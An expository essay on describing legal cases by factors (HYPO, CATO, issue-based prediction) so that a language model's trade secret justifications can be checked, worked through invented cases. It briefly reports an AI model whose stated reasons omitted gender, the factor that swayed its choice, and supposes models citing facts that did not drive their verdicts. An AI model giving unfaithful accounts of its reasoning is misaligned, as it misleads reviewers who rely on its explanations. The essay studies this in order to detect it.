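# Legal Factors as a Template for Checkable Language Model Justifications

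## What an auditable justification has to show

In research on artificial intelligence and law, a factor is a recurring pattern of fact that is either present or absent in a case and always favours the same side. For example, a signed nondisclosure agreement helps a company that accuses another of taking its secrets. Since the late 1980s, researchers have built programs that describe cases using such patterns and argue for an outcome by comparing a new case with decided ones. The best known are HYPO and CATO. Large language models now write legal justifications too, usually in free prose. Describing cases through factors might give reviewers of that prose something more definite to check.

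In an invented dispute, Arden sues Brock for using Arden's curing method in a paint for ship hulls. Arden makes a coating that keeps ice off wind turbine blades, and no other company makes one. Brock services Arden's mixing equipment and signed a nondisclosure agreement before its technicians first entered the plant. Arden keeps the mixing room locked and lets only six employees open the recipe files, but it described parts of the curing method to two customers without asking them to keep the information confidential.

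Given the case file, a language model outputs a decision for Arden. Its justification is that Arden guarded its method carefully and Brock had promised in writing to keep the method confidential. The justification adds that the little two customers learned did not make the method public, and that a firm in Brock's position should have known better.

A reviewer could easily check the agreement, because it is in the file. But "with care" might refer to the lock, the file permissions or nothing in particular. The reviewer also can't tell from the explanation whether the agreement affected the answer, or whether the model would find for Arden again in a slightly stronger case.

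A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding each result to the text so far. Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, either because a user asks for it or because training has encouraged it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical model first works out that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

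Writing out the steps often improves a language model's answer, but the steps need not describe the numerical operations inside the model that produced it. The text still looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025, and counted 217 whose central claims depend on the text reflecting the model's actual computation.

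### Four properties of a justification

Plausibility is how convincing a justification is to its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating it from how the model actually reached its answer. The explanation in the Arden case is plausible. Adding that Brock had bribed Arden's chief chemist would make it more plausible, even though the file mentions no bribe.

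The justification would then lack grounding, the property that every factor it cites is present in the case record. A reviewer can check grounding by reading the file, without knowing anything about the model. However, a fact can be real and still not support the conclusion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper, similarly warns that a legal claim can cite a real source that does not support it. Grounding also doesn't show what determined the model's decision. A model that simply finds for whichever company the file names first could still cite the agreement and the locked room, which are both real, even though neither affected its decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) report that models can likewise name legal authorities correctly while the verdict does not depend on them.

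A justification is causally faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) define causal faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with the concepts that changed the answer. An explanation can therefore fail by citing a concept that didn't affect the answer or by omitting one that did.

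Their opening example is of explanations that omit an influential factor. They asked GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, giving a line or so about each person's character and skills. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender, so a reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that gender affected the choice.

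Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation identify all the causally important influences and describe correctly how they relate to one another. An explanation can be faithful in this sense without accounting for every internal operation or giving a good reason. Suppose the model that favours first-named companies decided for Arden, and its justification was that the file names Arden first. That justification would be perfectly faithful, but no reviewer would accept it.

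Reading an explanation more carefully does not show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so their judgements measure plausibility instead. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. A test of faithfulness has to go beyond the text, for example by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes, and even then the evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the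 task and the model.

Cross-case consistency means that a model's decisions on related cases do not contradict one another under a stated rule. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes treating similar cases alike as a fundamental principle of justice, but testing it requires a definition of similarity. One candidate is the result model, under which a precedent binds every later case that is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) illustrates a violation with two trade secret cases. The plaintiff won the earlier case, but the defendant wins the later one, even though it has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant.

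The model in the Arden case would break this rule if it found for Arden on the original file but for Brock on a copy in which Arden had told its customers nothing. Both justifications might still read well and cite only real facts. Conversely, a model that always finds for the plaintiff never contradicts itself under the result model, even though the factors it cites have no effect on its answer.

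None of the four properties amounts to correctness. A model can apply a mistaken view of the law consistently and report it faithfully.

Legal papers often use "faithfulness" to mean grounding. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, had language models argue from lists of factors and measured faithfulness as the absence of invented factors. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, label an answer's faithfulness by how far the supplied legal passages support it. They score correctness separately, since a supported answer can still be wrong in law. Both measures are useful, but even a perfect score on either would not show what produced the answer. It is clearer to call what they measure "grounding" and to keep "faithfulness" for whether the stated reasons actually produced the answer.

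### Trade secret law in outline

HYPO and CATO both dealt with United States trade secret law, and Arden is also a trade secret case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023), most states have adopted some version of a model statute first published in 1979, and a parallel federal law has let trade secret owners sue in federal court since 2016.

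The federal definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), sets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Congressional Research Service describes need-to-know access, nondisclosure agreements for employees and secure computer networks as typical protective measures.

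To win, the plaintiff must show misappropriation as well as ownership of a secret. Under the United States Code, a defendant is liable for acquiring a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, was obtained by improper means such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. It is also liable for using a secret without consent if it knew, or had reason to know, that it had learned the secret under a duty of confidence. The Code expressly excludes reverse engineering (working out from a product how it was made) and independent discovery from improper means.

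Researchers later arranged these requirements as a set of issues. An issue is a legal question that a court must settle on the way to the outcome. In the scheme that Bench-Capon describes in *HYPO's Legacy*, the plaintiff has to show that the information was valuable and that it made efforts to keep it secret. It must then show either that the defendant obtained the information by improper means or that the defendant used it in breach of a confidential relationship. (The statute counts breach of a duty of secrecy among the improper means; the scheme keeps the two apart.)

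### The invented cases as sets of factors

Factors sit between the raw facts and the issues, and they make cases with quite different facts comparable. Arden's locked room and restricted files together become one factor, security measures, and a guarded gate at another company would count as the same factor. CATO's catalogue has 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with F9 left vacant, and the wording of each matters. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) gives the example of F16, which applies when someone could learn the information by reverse engineering, and F25, which applies only when the defendant did so.

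A factor is either present or absent. Arden told two customers about its method, and F10, disclosure to outsiders, would apply in the same way if it had told fifty. As Bench-Capon explains, an analyst decides which factors a case contains, and the program then works only with those factors.

An analyst might find four factors in the Arden file. The nondisclosure agreement (F4), the security measures (F6) and the unique product (F15) favour Arden, the plaintiff. The disclosure to outsiders (F10) favours Brock.

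The variant changes two facts. Other companies now make de-icing coatings using their own methods, so F15 no longer applies. Arden's chief chemist has also described the curing method in a talk at a public trade fair. This adds F27, disclosure in a public forum, which favors the defendant.

Two decided cases serve as precedents. In precedent A, the plaintiff had a nondisclosure agreement and security measures. It won, even though it had told outsiders about its product and a competitor could have reverse-engineered the information. In precedent B, the plaintiff had security measures but no nondisclosure agreement. It had disclosed information to outsiders and in a public forum, and it lost. All four cases are invented, but the factors and their links to issues come from the research literature.

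| Factor | Favours | Issue | New case | Variant | Precedent A | Precedent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4 Nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Secrecy efforts; confidential relationship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| F6 Security measures | Plaintiff | Secrecy efforts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F15 Unique product | Plaintiff | Value | Yes | No | No | No |
| F10 Disclosure to outsiders | Defendant | Secrecy efforts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
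| F16 Reverse-engineerable information | Defendant | Value | No | No | Yes | No |
| F27 Disclosure in a public forum | Defendant | Value | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner | | | Undecided | Undecided | Plaintiff | Defendant |

F27 bears on value, while F10 bears on efforts at secrecy. This difference may stem from the statute, which requires a trade secret's value to come from its not being generally known. A public talk could make the information generally known and so remove that value.

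### The proposal

Suppose a language model had to justify its decisions using a fixed list of factors, a fixed list of issues and a stock of decided cases. For the new case, it might state that only factors F4, F6, F10 and F15 are present. It might add that F4 and F6 outweigh F10 on the issue of secrecy, that F15 supports a finding of value, and that F4 establishes a confidential relationship. It could cite precedent A on the ground that Arden's position is at least as strong as that of the plaintiff who won there.

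A reviewer can check each of these statements. If the justification cites F4, the reviewer can check grounding by looking for the agreement in the file. To test whether F4 mattered, the reviewer can remove the agreement and run the model again. If neither the answer nor the model's confidence in it changes, the claim that F4 was a reason is in doubt. The reviewer can check the appeal to precedent A by comparing two columns of the table. Arden has both of the earlier plaintiff's strengths and one more, and only one of that plaintiff's two weaknesses, so the claim holds. To test consistency, the reviewer can create more cases by adding and removing factors, then check whether the model's decisions on them conform to the result model.

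The model's original explanation gives a reviewer much less to check. Nobody can delete from the file the fact that a firm in Brock's position "ought to have known better", because it is unclear which fact the phrase refers to. Two reviewers could also disagree about whether a later decision for another defendant was inconsistent with the explanation. Santosh and colleagues make the related complaint that systems that predict legal outcomes directly from text often fail to supply usable justifications tied to the appropriate legal concepts. If factors, issues and precedents were fixed in advance, the reviewer and the model would at least be using the same list of possible reasons.

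## How HYPO and CATO argue from factors

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO in 1987, and Ashley's 1990 book describes the finished program. Given the facts of a trade secret dispute, HYPO finds relevant past cases and uses them to build arguments for either side. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later turned the method into CATO, a program developed at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students to argue with cases.

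### Dimensions

Two cases can be legally similar but share almost no facts. One well-known line of cases involved a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn. Bench-Capon explains that these cases were linked because each object was dangerous but not visibly so. A program that compared only the objects would find no similarity.

HYPO therefore compares cases by their dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of a case whose values range from favouring one side to favouring the other. HYPO has 13 dimensions. One is the number of people to whom the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed its secret. Another is the plaintiff's security measures, graded in eight steps from minimal measures to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Several dimensions have only two values, such as whether the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement. A few have just one value. For example, it helps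 the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of its employees, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant, so the dimension doesn't apply when there was no bribe.

Ashley's program, HYPO, argues from individual precedents. It held 33 cases, many of which used no more than four or five dimensions. With thousands of cases, one could have fitted a statistical boundary between those that plaintiffs won and those that defendants won. Bench-Capon points out that 33 were far too few for this, and that lawyers don't reason that way anyway.

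### Choosing a precedent

HYPO first collects every precedent that shares at least one dimension with the new case. It then orders them by overlap, which the literature calls on-pointness. Let S(P) be the set of dimensions that precedent P shares with the new case. P is more on point than another precedent Q only if

S(Q) ⊊ S(P),

which means that P shares everything that Q shares and at least one dimension more.

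One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension the other shares, and at least one more. In Ashley's example, *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets, the precedent *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the new case and *Automated Systems* shares two. *Space Aero* is not more on point, because its three dimensions do not include both of the other two. This rule works without assigning weights to the dimensions, but it leaves many pairs of precedents unranked.

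The same test applies to factors. The new case shares F4 (nondisclosure agreement), F6 (security measures) and F10 (disclosure to outsiders) with precedent A, which the plaintiff won. It shares only F6 and F10 with precedent B, which the defendant won, so A is more on point than B.

The variant, which includes the chief chemist's public talk (F27), still shares F4, F6 and F10 with A, and shares F6, F10 and F27 with B. Neither set contains the other, so neither precedent is more on point.

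### The three-ply argument

HYPO arranges its arguments in three steps, or plies. One side cites the most on-point precedent it can find that supports its position. The other side responds by distinguishing that precedent and citing counterexamples, which are precedents at least as on point that had the opposite outcome. The first side then rebuts the response.

A distinction is a difference that makes the new case weaker than the precedent for the side citing it. In *USM*, the rivet case, the plaintiff cites *Space Aero*. The defendant can answer that the plaintiff in *USM* disclosed its secrets to outsiders, while the plaintiff in *Space Aero* did not. It can also cite *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which defendants won, as counterexamples. In the third ply, the plaintiff can distinguish those cases, emphasise points on which its own case is stronger than the precedent, or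 show that a weakness doesn't rule out a win by citing a case where a plaintiff at least as weak on that dimension still won.

In the new case, Arden cites A. Brock can't distinguish A, because the only two differences are Arden's unique product (F15) and the reverse-engineerable information in A (F16), and both help Arden. Brock also can't use B as a counterexample, because A is more on point. If Brock cited B first, Arden could answer with A.

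The variant gives Brock more to say. F27 distinguishes A, because the plaintiff in A never disclosed its information in a public forum. Brock can also try B as a counterexample, though descriptions of the programs disagree about whether it qualifies:

- In Bench-Capon's account of HYPO, *Automated Systems* counts as equally on point with *Space Aero* even though it shares fewer dimensions. It is enough that neither precedent is more on point than the other, so B qualifies.
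- Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, compares the number of shared factors. B qualifies here too, with three against three. The same count would have excluded *Automated Systems*.
- Bench-Capon (1997), in *Arguing With Cases*, requires a counterexample to contain every factor that the cited case shares with the new one. B has no nondisclosure agreement, so it fails.

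To judge Brock's reply, a reviewer would need to know which definition a program uses. If B does qualify, Arden can distinguish it because Brock signed a nondisclosure agreement and the defendant in B did not. Arden must still answer F27. Under HYPO's list of moves, Arden can do so only by citing a precedent in which the plaintiff won despite an equally public disclosure, and neither A nor B is such a case. CATO added another kind of answer.

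### From dimensions to factors

Aleven and Ashley eventually applied CATO's 26 factors to 148 cases. Each factor corresponds roughly to a point or a range on a dimension. Bench-Capon matches the factors to the dimensions, and some of the matches follow.

| HYPO dimension | Values in HYPO | Factors in CATO |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | Number of people told | F10 anywhere except the plaintiff's end; F27 at a point towards the defendant's end |
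| Security measures adopted | Eight steps | F6 anywhere except the defendant's end; F19 (no security measures) at the defendant's end |
| Competitive advantage gained | Time and money saved | F8 (competitive advantage) at the plaintiff's end |
| Disclosures subject to restriction | Percentage, with only 0 and 100 in use | F12 (outsider disclosures restricted) at the plaintiff's end |
| Nondisclosure agreement with the defendant | Yes or no | F4 at the plaintiff's end |

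Some CATO factors, including F15 and F16, have no counterpart in HYPO. Most of these concern proper and improper ways of finding out the information.

Factors make cases much easier to compare, because a program only has to check which factors appear in each case. HYPO, however, works from the facts, and the parties can argue about where on a dimension a fact stops helping one side and starts helping the other. In CATO, the analyst who assigns the factors decides this before the argument begins.

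Suppose a plaintiff in an earlier case had told fifty customers its secret and still won. With HYPO, Arden could cite that case and add that its own disclosure was much smaller. With CATO, both cases have F10, which doesn't record the size of the disclosure. Arden's locked room and restricted files raise the same difficulty. HYPO places them somewhere along the eight steps of its security dimension, but a CATO analyst who assigns F6 has already decided that they are good enough to count in Arden's favour. A stricter analyst might assign neither F6 nor F19. As Bench-Capon notes in the 2021 paper, a plaintiff can take some measures but not enough to give a court a reason to find in its favour.

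In CATO, the trade fair talk adds a separate item to the list. HYPO puts F10 and F27 on the same dimension, so the talk would move Arden's case further towards the defendant's end, and Brock would argue that Arden told far more people than the plaintiff in A did.

The loss mattered little for CATO because Aleven and Ashley wanted to teach students which differences between two cases can serve as distinctions, and students can learn that from cases an analyst has already coded. It matters more when checking a justification, because the list of factors doesn't show where the analyst drew the line or how close the facts came to it.

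### Comparing two cases

When CATO compares a new case with a precedent, every factor falls into one of seven groups. The table shows these groups for three of the comparisons above.

| Group | New case and A | Variant and A | Variant and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff factors in both | F4, F6 | F4, F6 | F6 |
| Defendant factors in both | F10 | F10 | F10, F27 |
| Plaintiff factors only in the undecided case | F15 | None | F4 |
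| Defendant factors only in the undecided case | None | F27 | None |
| Plaintiff factors only in the precedent | None | None | None |
| Defendant factors only in the precedent | F16 | F16 | None |
| Factors in neither | 21 others | 21 others | 22 others |

Because the plaintiff won A, Brock can distinguish it only by a defendant factor that A lacks or a plaintiff factor that the undecided case lacks. F27 is the only such factor. F16 is also a difference between the cases, but it can't help Brock because it means that the plaintiff in A won despite a weakness that Arden doesn't have. For B, which the defendant won, the roles are reversed, and Arden's only distinction is F4.

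### The factor hierarchy

Some distinctions matter more than others. Judging how much F27 matters requires knowing why a public disclosure hurts a plaintiff, which a list of factors doesn't explain. CATO partly explains this with the factor hierarchy, a graph that links factors to intermediate concerns, and those concerns to the issues they bear on. An intermediate concern is a more general description, such as that people outside the plaintiff's business know the information. Each link either supports or opposes the item above it, and Aleven marked some links as stronger than others.

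For example, F4 supports the conclusion that the parties had a confidentiality agreement, and F23, a waiver of confidentiality, opposes it. The waiver clearly prevails. Other conflicts have no general answer. For instance, if a defendant deceived the plaintiff but also reverse-engineered the product, the hierarchy alone may not be enough to decide whether the defendant used questionable means.

*Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) rebuilt CATO as a logic program and listed Aleven's links. The links that bear on the public talk are listed below.

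| Concern or issue | Supported by | Opposed by |
|---|---|---|
| F106 Information known | F20 (known to competitors), F27 | F15, F123 |
| F108 Information available elsewhere | F16, F24 (obtainable elsewhere) | None |
| F105 Information known or available | F106, F108 | None |
| F104 Information valuable (issue) | F8, F15 | F105 |
| F123 Secrecy efforts towards outsiders | F12 | F10 |
| F102 Efforts to maintain secrecy (issue) | F6, F122 (efforts towards the defendant), F123 | F19, F23, F27 |

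Downplaying a distinction means arguing that it makes little difference because something in the other case plays a similar role. Arden starts at F27 and follows the supporting links upwards. The first link leads to F106 (information known). Precedent A has neither of the two factors that support F106, so the cases still differ there. The next link leads to F105 (information known or available), which F16 in precedent A also supports through F108. Arden can therefore argue that in both cases outsiders knew the information or could get it, and that the plaintiff in A still won.

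Emphasising a distinction means arguing that it reflects a deeper difference between the cases. Brock follows the same path but stops at F106. In the variant, people outside Arden's business actually know the method, because its chief chemist described it to them. There was no such disclosure in A, where a competitor could have worked out the information only by taking the product apart.

Both arguments follow from the simplified procedures that Bench-Capon set out in 1997. To emphasise a distinction, one looks for the highest concern that the distinction supports and that nothing in the other case supports. To downplay it, one looks for the lowest concern that both cases support. In CATO's own procedures, how abstractly a difference is described also depends on strategy. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), these procedures block interpretations that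 other factors strongly contradict.

Brock seems to have the stronger argument here. The closest common ancestor of F16 and F27 is two levels up the hierarchy, which makes them cousins. In his history of HYPO, Bench-Capon treats a distinction as easy to downplay when the other case has a sibling factor, and as significant when it has nothing closer than a cousin. The 2021 paper requires only a common ancestor, but adds that a closer one makes the reply more persuasive.

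The table of the invented cases lists F27 only under value because it follows a later, simpler assignment of factors to issues. In Aleven's hierarchy, F27 also directly opposes F102, efforts to maintain secrecy, and F16 has no link to that issue. So even if Arden wins the point about value, Brock can argue that a company whose chief chemist describes its method at a trade fair is not trying very hard to keep it secret. Arden's best reply may be that the plaintiff in A had also told outsiders (F10), although that factor is linked to F102 only indirectly. Bench-Capon's simplified procedures follow only supporting links, so they would miss this part of the argument.

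Without a hierarchy, a program can produce replies that are formally correct but make little sense. Bench-Capon gives an example from a later system that used CATO's factors without their links. The defendant had deceived the plaintiff in the precedent but had bribed an employee in the new case. The system allowed the reply that bribery and deception are both improper means, but it also allowed the reply that the information in the precedent had been available elsewhere, which offset the deception. Its definitions gave no reason to prefer the first reply, although any lawyer would.

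The links are themselves judgements about the law that people can dispute. For example, Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues quote a passage in which Aleven says that a product's uniqueness (F15) suggests that outsiders don't know the information, unless the plaintiff has disclosed it in a public forum (F27). He regards this as common sense that needs no precedent. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reasoned instead that if a product is still unique after a public disclosure, the disclosure probably had little effect. In their program, uniqueness can therefore outweigh the disclosure, but only if the plaintiff's secrecy efforts towards outsiders (F123) still stand. If Arden's coating had remained unique in the variant, the program would reach Aleven's conclusion that outsiders knew the method, because telling the two customers (F10) defeats F123. If Arden had told its customers nothing, the program's conclusion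 would differ from his.

### CATO's eight moves

Aleven listed eight argument moves, several of which come from HYPO. Downplaying and emphasising are new, since both depend on the hierarchy. The invented cases can illustrate six of the eight moves, and real cases can illustrate the other two.

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Draw an analogy to a favourable case | In the new case, Arden cites A |
| Distinguish an unfavourable case | In the variant, Arden points out that B involved no nondisclosure agreement |
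| Downplay a distinction | In the variant, Arden answers F27 by pointing to F16 in A |
| Emphasise a distinction | In the variant, Brock replies that outsiders had not actually learned the information in A |
| Cite a favourable case to emphasise a strength | In the new case, Arden cites *Mason* for its unique product |
| Cite a favourable case to show that a weakness is not fatal | In the variant, Arden cites *Goldberg* for its public disclosure |
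| Answer with a more on-point counterexample | In the new case, Brock cites B and Arden answers with A |
| Answer with an equally on-point counterexample | In the variant, Arden cites A and Brock answers with B |

In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the plaintiff had a unique product, a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, and won even though others could easily duplicate the recipe. In *Goldberg v. Medtronic*, the plaintiff won despite having disclosed its information to outsiders and in a public forum. The court held that Medtronic could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful ways it could have gotten the idea but had not used. Although Brock never signed an agreement with anyone in that case, *Goldberg* would give Arden a much stronger answer to F27 than F16 does. How well a party can argue depends heavily on which precedents the program holds.

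### CATO in the classroom

Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, tested an early version of CATO that contained 45 cases on 17 first-semester law students at Pittsburgh. Seven students worked with CATO in pairs for two two-hour sessions. Ashley tutored them, and Aleven typed their queries into the program. The other ten spent the same time in a class with legal methods instructors, where they searched a commercial database for cases and practised arguing aloud. Both groups took a written take-home exam before and after.

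Before the teaching, the CATO group averaged 52% of the maximum score on the questions that asked for arguments, and the control group averaged 56%. Afterwards, the averages were 41% and 46%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The fall in both groups' scores is weak evidence that the students got worse, because the second exam had different graders and differed in difficulty. The results are also weak evidence of how well CATO teaches by itself, because there were so few students and one of the program's designers was the tutor.

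Aleven and Ashley had also mixed CATO's answers with the students' without telling the graders. CATO's answers scored 68% on the first exam and 78% on the second, higher than any student's. The graders didn't know CATO's model of argument, although their criteria were compatible with it. Aleven and Ashley concede that the program's answers may have scored well partly because they were better organised, or even because they were printed.

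A larger test followed in a second-semester legal writing course. *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (Aleven and Ashley, 1997) reports that three weeks with CATO significantly improved students' basic skills, about as much as small-group teaching by a highly experienced instructor. However, the CATO students were less well prepared to write a legal memo. *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation* (Aleven) suggests this was because CATO taught skills one component at a time, while students need to meet the full complexity of a problem from the start. In a blind test, CATO's own answers were among the best in the class on argument skills but below average as memos.

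The sessions in the 1995 study also show what the factors leave out. Students were working on a dispute called *Motorola* and wanted to cite *Eaton*, a defendant's win that shared five of its seven factors. CATO would have distinguished *Eaton* partly because the information there could be reverse engineered. The students replied that competitors already knew the information in both cases, so it hardly mattered whether they could have worked it out from the product. They also doubted that *Motorola* involved a bribe, because the defendant might have offered high salaries just to attract skilled workers. Both arguments depend on knowing what the factors mean and what happened in the cases. In each recorded session, Aleven and Ashley found between 4 and 10 places where students used knowledge that CATO didn't have.

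One student proposed that security measures can't help a plaintiff that has disclosed its secret to outsiders or whose competitors already know it. He predicted that the defendant would have won every such case. He could test this immediately by searching CATO for combinations of factors, and he was surprised to find cases that contradicted him. Precedent A would also have contradicted him, since its plaintiff won with both F6 and F10. A theory in ordinary prose about plaintiffs who had been "careful enough" would have been much harder to refute.

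### What a reviewer can check

Once an analyst has assigned the factors, a reviewer can check most of a CATO argument by hand. The reviewer can count the factors to confirm that A shares three with the variant, and compare the two lists to confirm that F27 is the only distinction. To check whether F16 plays a similar part, the reviewer can trace both factors up the hierarchy. Two reviewers who use the same lists, links and definition of on-pointness should reach the same answers.

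They could still disagree about whether a talk at a trade fair is enough for F27, whether Aleven drew the right links, or who wins the argument. In the variant, CATO's moves give Arden a reason to dismiss F27 and Brock a reason to insist on it, and the reader has to choose between them. As Bench-Capon observes, this is less of a problem when explaining a case a court has already decided, because the outcome shows which reply succeeded.

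HYPO and CATO can each argue for either side of a case, so an argument for Arden is no evidence that Arden should win. Researchers later scored versions of both on predicting outcomes, which Bench-Capon calls a little unfair because the programs were not designed to decide cases. Since they reach no verdict, the question of whether the argument caused the verdict arises only for a system that outputs both, as a language model can.

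## How issue-based prediction decides a case

Issue-based prediction (IBP) outputs a verdict and the reasons for it. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley published the program in 2003 and built it on CATO's factors and cases. In the variant, CATO gives Arden and Brock an argument each, while IBP predicts which of them will win.

### The issue tree

CATO has a separate factor hierarchy for each of its five issues. Bench-Capon (2023), in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, explains that IBP ties these together into one tree with the outcome at its root. The links between issues come from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law, and IBP treats them as strict logic:

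plaintiff wins = value AND secrecy efforts AND ((use AND confidential relationship) OR improper means)

Arden must therefore win on both value and secrecy efforts, but either kind of misappropriation is enough.

| Issue | Plaintiff factors | Defendant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Value | F8 competitive advantage, F15 unique product | F11 non-technical knowledge, F16 reverse-engineerable, F20 known to competitors, F24 obtainable elsewhere, F27 disclosed in public forum |
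| Secrecy efforts | F4 nondisclosure agreement, F6 security measures, F12 outsider disclosures restricted | F10 disclosed to outsiders, F19 no security measures |
| Use | F7 brought tools, F8, F14 restricted materials used, F18 identical products | F17 independently generated, F25 reverse-engineered |
| Confidential relationship | F4, F13 noncompetition agreement, F21 knew information was confidential | F1 disclosed in negotiations, F5 agreement not specific, F23 waiver of confidentiality |
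| Improper means | F2 bribed employee, F7, F14, F22 invasive techniques, F26 deception | F17, F25 |

These lists follow Bench-Capon's history of HYPO, except that F5 and F11 follow Bench-Capon's 2021 paper on issues. IBP ignores F3, which applies when an employee developed the information alone.

### The algorithm

*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version of IBP, sets out the procedure roughly as follows.

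1. If no factor in the new case bears on an issue, the issue is unraised and IBP uses a default. Four of the five issues in the table default to the plaintiff. Improper means has no default, so IBP abstains on it.
2. If all the factors on an issue favour the same side, that side wins the issue.
3. If the factors conflict, IBP looks for precedents that contain all of them. If one side won every such precedent, that side wins the issue.
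4. If the matching precedents have different winners, IBP tries to explain away the ones that defendants won. It can discard such a precedent if it contains a knock-out factor (an unusually strong one) that the new case lacks. If IBP can discard them all, the plaintiff wins the issue. Otherwise the defendant does.
5. If no precedent matches, IBP drops one of the plaintiff's factors and searches again, doing this for each of them in turn. The plaintiff wins the issue if every search that finds precedents comes out for the plaintiff. If one comes out for the defendant, or if no search finds anything, IBP abstains.
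6. IBP then combines the results. The plaintiff needs every issue joined by "and" but only one of those joined by "or".

The structure of the tree may explain why Step 4 treats the two sides differently. A plaintiff who won must have won on both value and secrecy efforts, so the win is evidence about each. A defendant has to defeat only one of them, and IBP records only a case's factors and overall winner, so the defendant's win may have had nothing to do with the issue at hand. A knock-out factor suggests what else could have decided the case.

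Step 5 compares the case with weaker ones. Dropping a factor weakens the plaintiff's position, so if plaintiffs won without it, this plaintiff should win too. If they lost, this plaintiff might still win because of the extra factor, so IBP abstains.

According to *Models for Predicting Legal Outcomes* (Ashley, 2017), the original program has more knock-out factors than the open-source version and, unlike that version, abstains at step 4 when it can't explain away a contrary precedent. *Computer Models for Legal Prediction* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2006) describes IBP as testing hypotheses about who will win each issue. The program shows users the counterexamples it tries to explain away, so a reviewer can judge the explanation.

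### Knock-out and weak factors

Bench-Capon quotes two conditions for a knock-out factor. The factor must represent behaviour that trade secret law typically forbids or encourages, and when it is present, the side it favours must win at least 80% more often than that side's baseline. A weak factor raises the favoured side's chance of winning by less than 20% over the baseline.

If defendants won 40% of all cases, a defendant's factor would need a win rate of at least 72% to be a knock-out factor, and it would be weak below 48%. This is the natural reading of the thresholds, but it oddly means that a side that wins more than about 56% of all cases could have no knock-out factors, since no win rate can exceed 100%. Brüninghaus and Ashley may have meant something slightly different, or relied more on legal judgement than the thresholds imply.

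Weak factors can support other factors, but they can't raise an issue by themselves. Precedent A, which the plaintiff won, shows why this is useful. Its only factor on the issue of value is F16, the possibility of reverse engineering. If F16 were an ordinary factor, step 2 would decide that issue for the defendant, and the plaintiff would lose the case. Treating F16 as weak leaves the issue unraised, so the plaintiff wins it by default.

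### Running the invented cases

The table shows what the open-source version would do with the new case and the variant, with A and B as its only precedents.

| Issue | New case (F4, F6, F15, F10) | Variant (F4, F6, F10, F27) |
|---|---|---|
| Value | F15 is unopposed: plaintiff | F27 is unopposed: defendant |
| Secrecy efforts | F4 and F6 against F10, settled by A: plaintiff | F4 and F6 against F10, settled by A: plaintiff |
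| Use | Unraised: plaintiff | Unraised: plaintiff |
| Confidential relationship | F4 is unopposed: plaintiff | F4 is unopposed: plaintiff |
| Improper means | Unraised, no default: abstain | Unraised, no default: abstain |
| Outcome | Plaintiff | Defendant |

In the new case, the only conflict is over secrecy efforts. Precedent A matches because it contains F4, F6 and F10, and its plaintiff won. Precedent B doesn't match because it has no nondisclosure agreement. The guide's wording is imprecise, however, and in one place it has IBP collect every precedent that shares any of the factors. B would then count, but IBP could discard it because B contains the knock-out factor F27 and the new case doesn't. Arden wins on either reading. IBP's abstention on improper means doesn't change the result, because breach of confidence is enough.

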